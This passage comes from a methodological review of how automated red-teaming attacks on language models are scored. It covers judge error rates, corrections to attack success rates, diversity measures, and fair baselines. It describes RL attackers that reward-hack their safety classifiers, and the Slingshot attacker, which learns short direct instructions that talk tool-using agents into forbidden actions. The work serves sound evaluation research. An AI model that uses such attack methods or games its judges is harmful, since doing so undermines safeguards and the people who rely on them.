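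Suppose a single attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$. The judge flags a share TPR of the real failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless replies (its false positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will then average

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Two equally safe targets can get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each. Suppose both targets give harmful replies half the time. If the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones from the first target, but 76% and 16% from the second, the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each target, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

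Extra tries magnify these errors. An attack that succeeds 4% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries with probability

$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87.$$

The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will also have a measured success rate of about 87% with 50 tries per goal.

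### Replies that fool the judge

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B. A classifier labelled the replies as toxic, but the four that the paper prints as its main examples appear to be mislabelled. They are confused, but none is openly abusive. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model explains that a language model cannot realistically become a doctor. Four examples are too few to show whether the other 192 replies were toxic.

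One remedy is to test whether each attack achieved its specific goal. Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker with OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe text, as the only measure of success. The attacker succeeded 96% of the time according to that classifier, but 0% when judged by yes-or-no questions about each attack's specific goal. They saw some anecdotal evidence that such questions reduce reward hacking, but consider reward hacking an open problem.

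Another remedy is to use more judges for testing than for training. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained its attacker with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it by a vote among five judges. GPT-4o-mini was one of the five, so the test was only partly independent.

The strongest remedy is to check whether the target took the action the attacker wanted, rather than interpret its text. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains prompt injections against agents that use tools, points out that a target can sound compliant without making the intended tool call. Checking actions works for goals with a visible effect, such as a bank transfer, but not for goals such as drawing out dangerous advice.

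### Replies that resemble a reference answer

Attackers built like RLbreaker earn rewards when the target's reply has an embedding close to that of a reference answer. But two texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if one complies and the other refuses. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues sent unedited requests to Llama 3.2 1B, the replies had an average similarity of 0.58, although only 13.8% counted as successes. The trained attacker raised the success rate to 36.8%, but the average similarity only to 0.63.

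Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can also miss real failures, because a target may answer the question differently from the reference. When they transferred RLbreaker's attacks to other models, the average similarity was 0.61 on both Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, but on the paper's other measure of success, the attacks scored 20% on Llama 2 and 55% on Mixtral.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues add a check for refusal words. It is necessary partly because the model that wrote their reference answers may have refused some requests, so a refusal could match the reference. But their list includes "no", which can easily appear in a compliant answer. With only 20 requests, it would be simple to read the reference answers and replace any refusals.

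### Attacks that shouldn't count

An attack can also succeed because the goal was harmless to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. They found that answering some of them, such as a request for tips on using dating apps for adults, would not violate the developers' policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

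A goal can also be too hard for the target to carry out. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker called Slingshot to talk an agent into using its tools for forbidden actions. If the agent fails because it can't follow the task, the attacker learns to write clearer instructions rather than to overcome a refusal. The researchers therefore made 100 attempts at each task with an untrained attacker. They kept a task for training only if more than half of the failures were refusals, and for testing only if more than 80% were.

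Other filters apply to the attacker's text. Slingshot's reward shrinks by up to 90% if the text is repetitive or incoherent, and Ding and colleagues use a separate classifier to detect gibberish. Beutel and colleagues reward prompts that stay close to an example of the requested attack. They also penalise length, because their attacker could make its prompts look more varied by padding them with arbitrary text. GPT-Red's automatic checks similarly reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out.

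### How reliable are the judges?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automated judges' ratings with human labels on replies elicited by attacks. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Human labellers rated 6,642 replies for compliance with the request. To compare models and attacks, the researchers used 2,746 of these, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

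The four judges did little better than guessing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for replies from Gemma 27B. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

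These figures come from unusually hard cases. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose an attack draws 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge always recognises. If the judge is right about 55 of the other 100, its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set but only 55% on the hard cases. The lower figure still matters because mistakes among flagged replies directly inflate the ASR.

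The labels also show that only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful replies, apparently having swapped the two percentages.) The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and models, so it doesn't measure StrongREJECT's accuracy in general.

Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, benefited most from such errors. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

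In a follow-up, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that HarmBench's creators had labelled by hand. *Recall*, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful replies that a judge flags. The last column is derived from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
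| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier classified 90% of these replies correctly, a far higher share than in the tests by Schwinn and colleagues. The replies had not been through StrongREJECT's filter, and they came from the set HarmBench's creators used to validate the classifier. The other three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might have raised their recall.

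Gao also added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged. This changed the verdicts of the three general-purpose models in 39% to 88% of cases, but those of the HarmBench classifier in only 0.4%. Such errors lower the measured ASR because successful attacks are counted as failures.

Like Schwinn and colleagues, Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This works well on Gao's own data, where it turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how often attacks succeed. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 5%, it would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower this only to 17%. Solving the earlier equation for $\alpha$ gives the right answer:

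$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.201 - 0.16}{0.974 - 0.16} \approx 0.05.$$

This correction applies to single tries and requires error rates measured on similar replies.

Stronger judges can do much better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the human majority on about 91% of nearly 1,000 replies. In a jailbreak study by Lin, Niu and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human labels on 96 of 100 replies. The comparison to a coin flip therefore describes older judges on difficult replies rather than all automated judging.

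The choice of judge still affects results. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) scored the same replies twice with one judge, and the two sets of pass-or-fail verdicts agreed 92.9% of the time. Five other recent judges agreed with the first set 77.7% to 89.6% of the time. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two targets.

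Repeating a judgement reduces random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language model judges in general, estimates that about 14 of 100 comparisons would be wrong if each were judged once, and about 5 if each were decided by a majority of 11 votes. Repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, which is the kind an attacker can learn to exploit.

### Measuring variety

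A red team also needs to know how many different weaknesses it has found. Self-BLEU, the measure used in the Gopher experiments, compares wording, so two prompts with the same meaning but different words look varied. Embeddings come closer to comparing meaning. For a prompt $p$, Ding and colleagues average its similarity to its $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(p)$ and subtract the result from 1:

$$D(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p' \in N_k(p)} \cos\big(\phi(p), \phi(p')\big).$$

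With an ordinary text encoder $\phi$, this measures how much the sentences differ. To measure how much the topics differ, Ding and colleagues instead embed the prompt and reply with Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained to distinguish kinds of harm.

The measures can give very different results. CALM, an earlier attacker with a reward for exploration, scored 0.209 for variety of wording, almost the same as RedTopic's 0.219. But its topic score was only 0.011, compared with RedTopic's 0.139, because CALM kept returning to stories about assassins. The topic measure favours RedTopic, which was trained on it, but the paper's examples also show CALM's repetition.

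Another approach is to sort attacks into tactics and calculate an effective number of tactics from their shares $p_i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Ten equally common tactics give a value of 10. If one tactic makes up 90% of the attacks and the other nine share the rest equally, the value is about 1.7. The value also depends on how finely the researchers divide the tactics.

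Variety is useful only among attacks that work. A model not trained as an attacker can write very varied prompts, but nearly all of them fail.

### Why success and variety pull apart

In the Gopher experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful. The mathematics of the penalty explains why. With penalty weight $\beta$ and starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy gives each prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

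$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes attack A and attack B 1% of the time each, and otherwise writes prompts that fail. The average reward is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for the failed prompts.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Attack A | Attack B | Failing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 87.9% |

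A weak penalty almost eliminates B, although B is nearly as good as A. A strong penalty keeps A and B in balance but also preserves the failures. The middle setting works well here, but when Hong and colleagues tried several weights in practice, none matched their own method on both success and variety.

Their method rewards novelty directly. The attacker gets less reward for a prompt that resembles its earlier ones in wording or embedding, so a successful attack brings less reward each time it is repeated. The attacker also gets a bonus for randomness, but randomness alone helped only slightly, since a random policy can keep drawing from the same few attacks.

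Hong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 attacker with three random seeds per method. When the target model continued film reviews, novelty rewards made the attacks more varied but left the success rate about the same. Against two instruction-following models, the rewards increased both variety and success rate, probably because wider exploration found attacks that the other methods missed.

Beutel and colleagues tested the same idea later in 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. In their own method, the attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal and earns a reward of

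$$1 - \max_{t<T}\ \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big),$$

where $p_T$ is the latest attack and $p_t$ an earlier one. The style embedding $\phi_{\text{style}}$ leaves out the part of the ordinary embedding that reflects the goal, so the attacker has to change its approach. The total reward is the product of the scores for success, variety, length and closeness to the example, which keeps the attacker from neglecting any of them. The table gives averages over three training runs.

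| Method | Success, general classifier | Variety | Success on the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.01 | 0.24 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal-specific rewards, one attempt | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Series of attempts, style reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

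Methods with higher attack success produced less varied attacks, except for the novelty method from Hong and colleagues. The last column shows that even the best method rarely achieved the goal it was given. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attacker often satisfied the general classifier and largely ignored the specific goal. They also found that attacks from models trained with Hong's novelty rewards looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher variety score.

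### Slingshot and short attacks

Attack success is easier to trust in Slingshot, a more recent case, because the test environment checks whether the target agent carried out the forbidden action. The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. During training, its target was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family with access to tools such as email and banking. Nellessen and Kachman trained the attacker on 70 tasks and tested it on 41 others, with 100 attempts at each.

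The trained attacker's average success rate on the test tasks was 67.0%, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers chose test tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten tries was 80.4%. If every task had a 67% success rate and the tries were independent, that chance would be nearly 100%, so the attacker must have succeeded reliably on most tasks and nearly always failed on some of the rest.

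The attacker converged on short requests phrased as direct instructions, typically about 70 tokens long, rather than the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Single-message attacks worked almost as well as conversations, with a peak success rate of 73.1% compared with 77.4%. Without the penalty for gibberish, attacks often grew to the 1,024-token limit, but only through repetition.

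The reward had no term for variety, so this convergence shows which kind of attack was easiest to learn and doesn't rule out other weaknesses. Separate training runs produced different versions of the short pattern, which suggests that combining several runs would add some variety.

The next table shows how the trained attacker did against other models without further training. The middle column is for the untrained attacker and gives the better result from two sets of instructions, where both were available.

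| Target | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training raised the attacker's success rate on Gemini by only about 15 percentage points, to 56.0%. On the last three models, training made the attacker slightly worse. All of these target models are now old.

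### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a trained attacker and simply repeating a request should give both the same number of queries to the target, including those used in training. Suppose an attacker trains with 10,000 queries and then makes one attempt at each of 100 goals, for an average of 101 queries per goal. With that budget, repeating a request that works 4% of the time would succeed at least once on about 98% of the goals. If the trained attacker instead attempted 10,000 goals, the average would be only two queries per goal and repetition would succeed on about 8%, so training is more worthwhile when the attacker can be reused on many goals.

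An attack should at least be compared with repeated sampling of the unedited request, with the target's sampling temperature set equally high for both. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline. An attacker that chooses edits should also be compared with random choices from the same list, carried out by the same helper model. Otherwise, success that comes from the helper's rewriting can be mistaken for the result of learning. PathSeeker's single agent, for example, barely beat random edits.

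Measuring attack success reliably requires several training runs. The novelty method in Beutel and colleagues' table had a spread of 0.42 over three runs, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated its performance. The number of goals matters too. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists small datasets and inconsistent methods among the problems that can make fair comparison impossible.

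The test should use goals that the attacker hasn't trained on, to check whether it has learned more than a set of memorised prompts. It should also use more than one target, including new ones, to check whether the attacker has found a widespread weakness or a quirk of one model. Slingshot's results show this distinction clearly.

Finally, attack success should be measured with a different judge from the one that supplied the training reward. Changing the judge removed most of PathSeeker's lead over GPTFuzzer on Llama 2. But a new judge may also favour one method, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

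*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to check a judge with a small set of human labels. A human annotator labelled 250 replies from four versions of an attack, in a sample weighted toward borderline cases, and agreed with the judge on 80%. Using human verdicts instead of the judge's would have changed the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, too little to reverse any of the paper's main comparisons.
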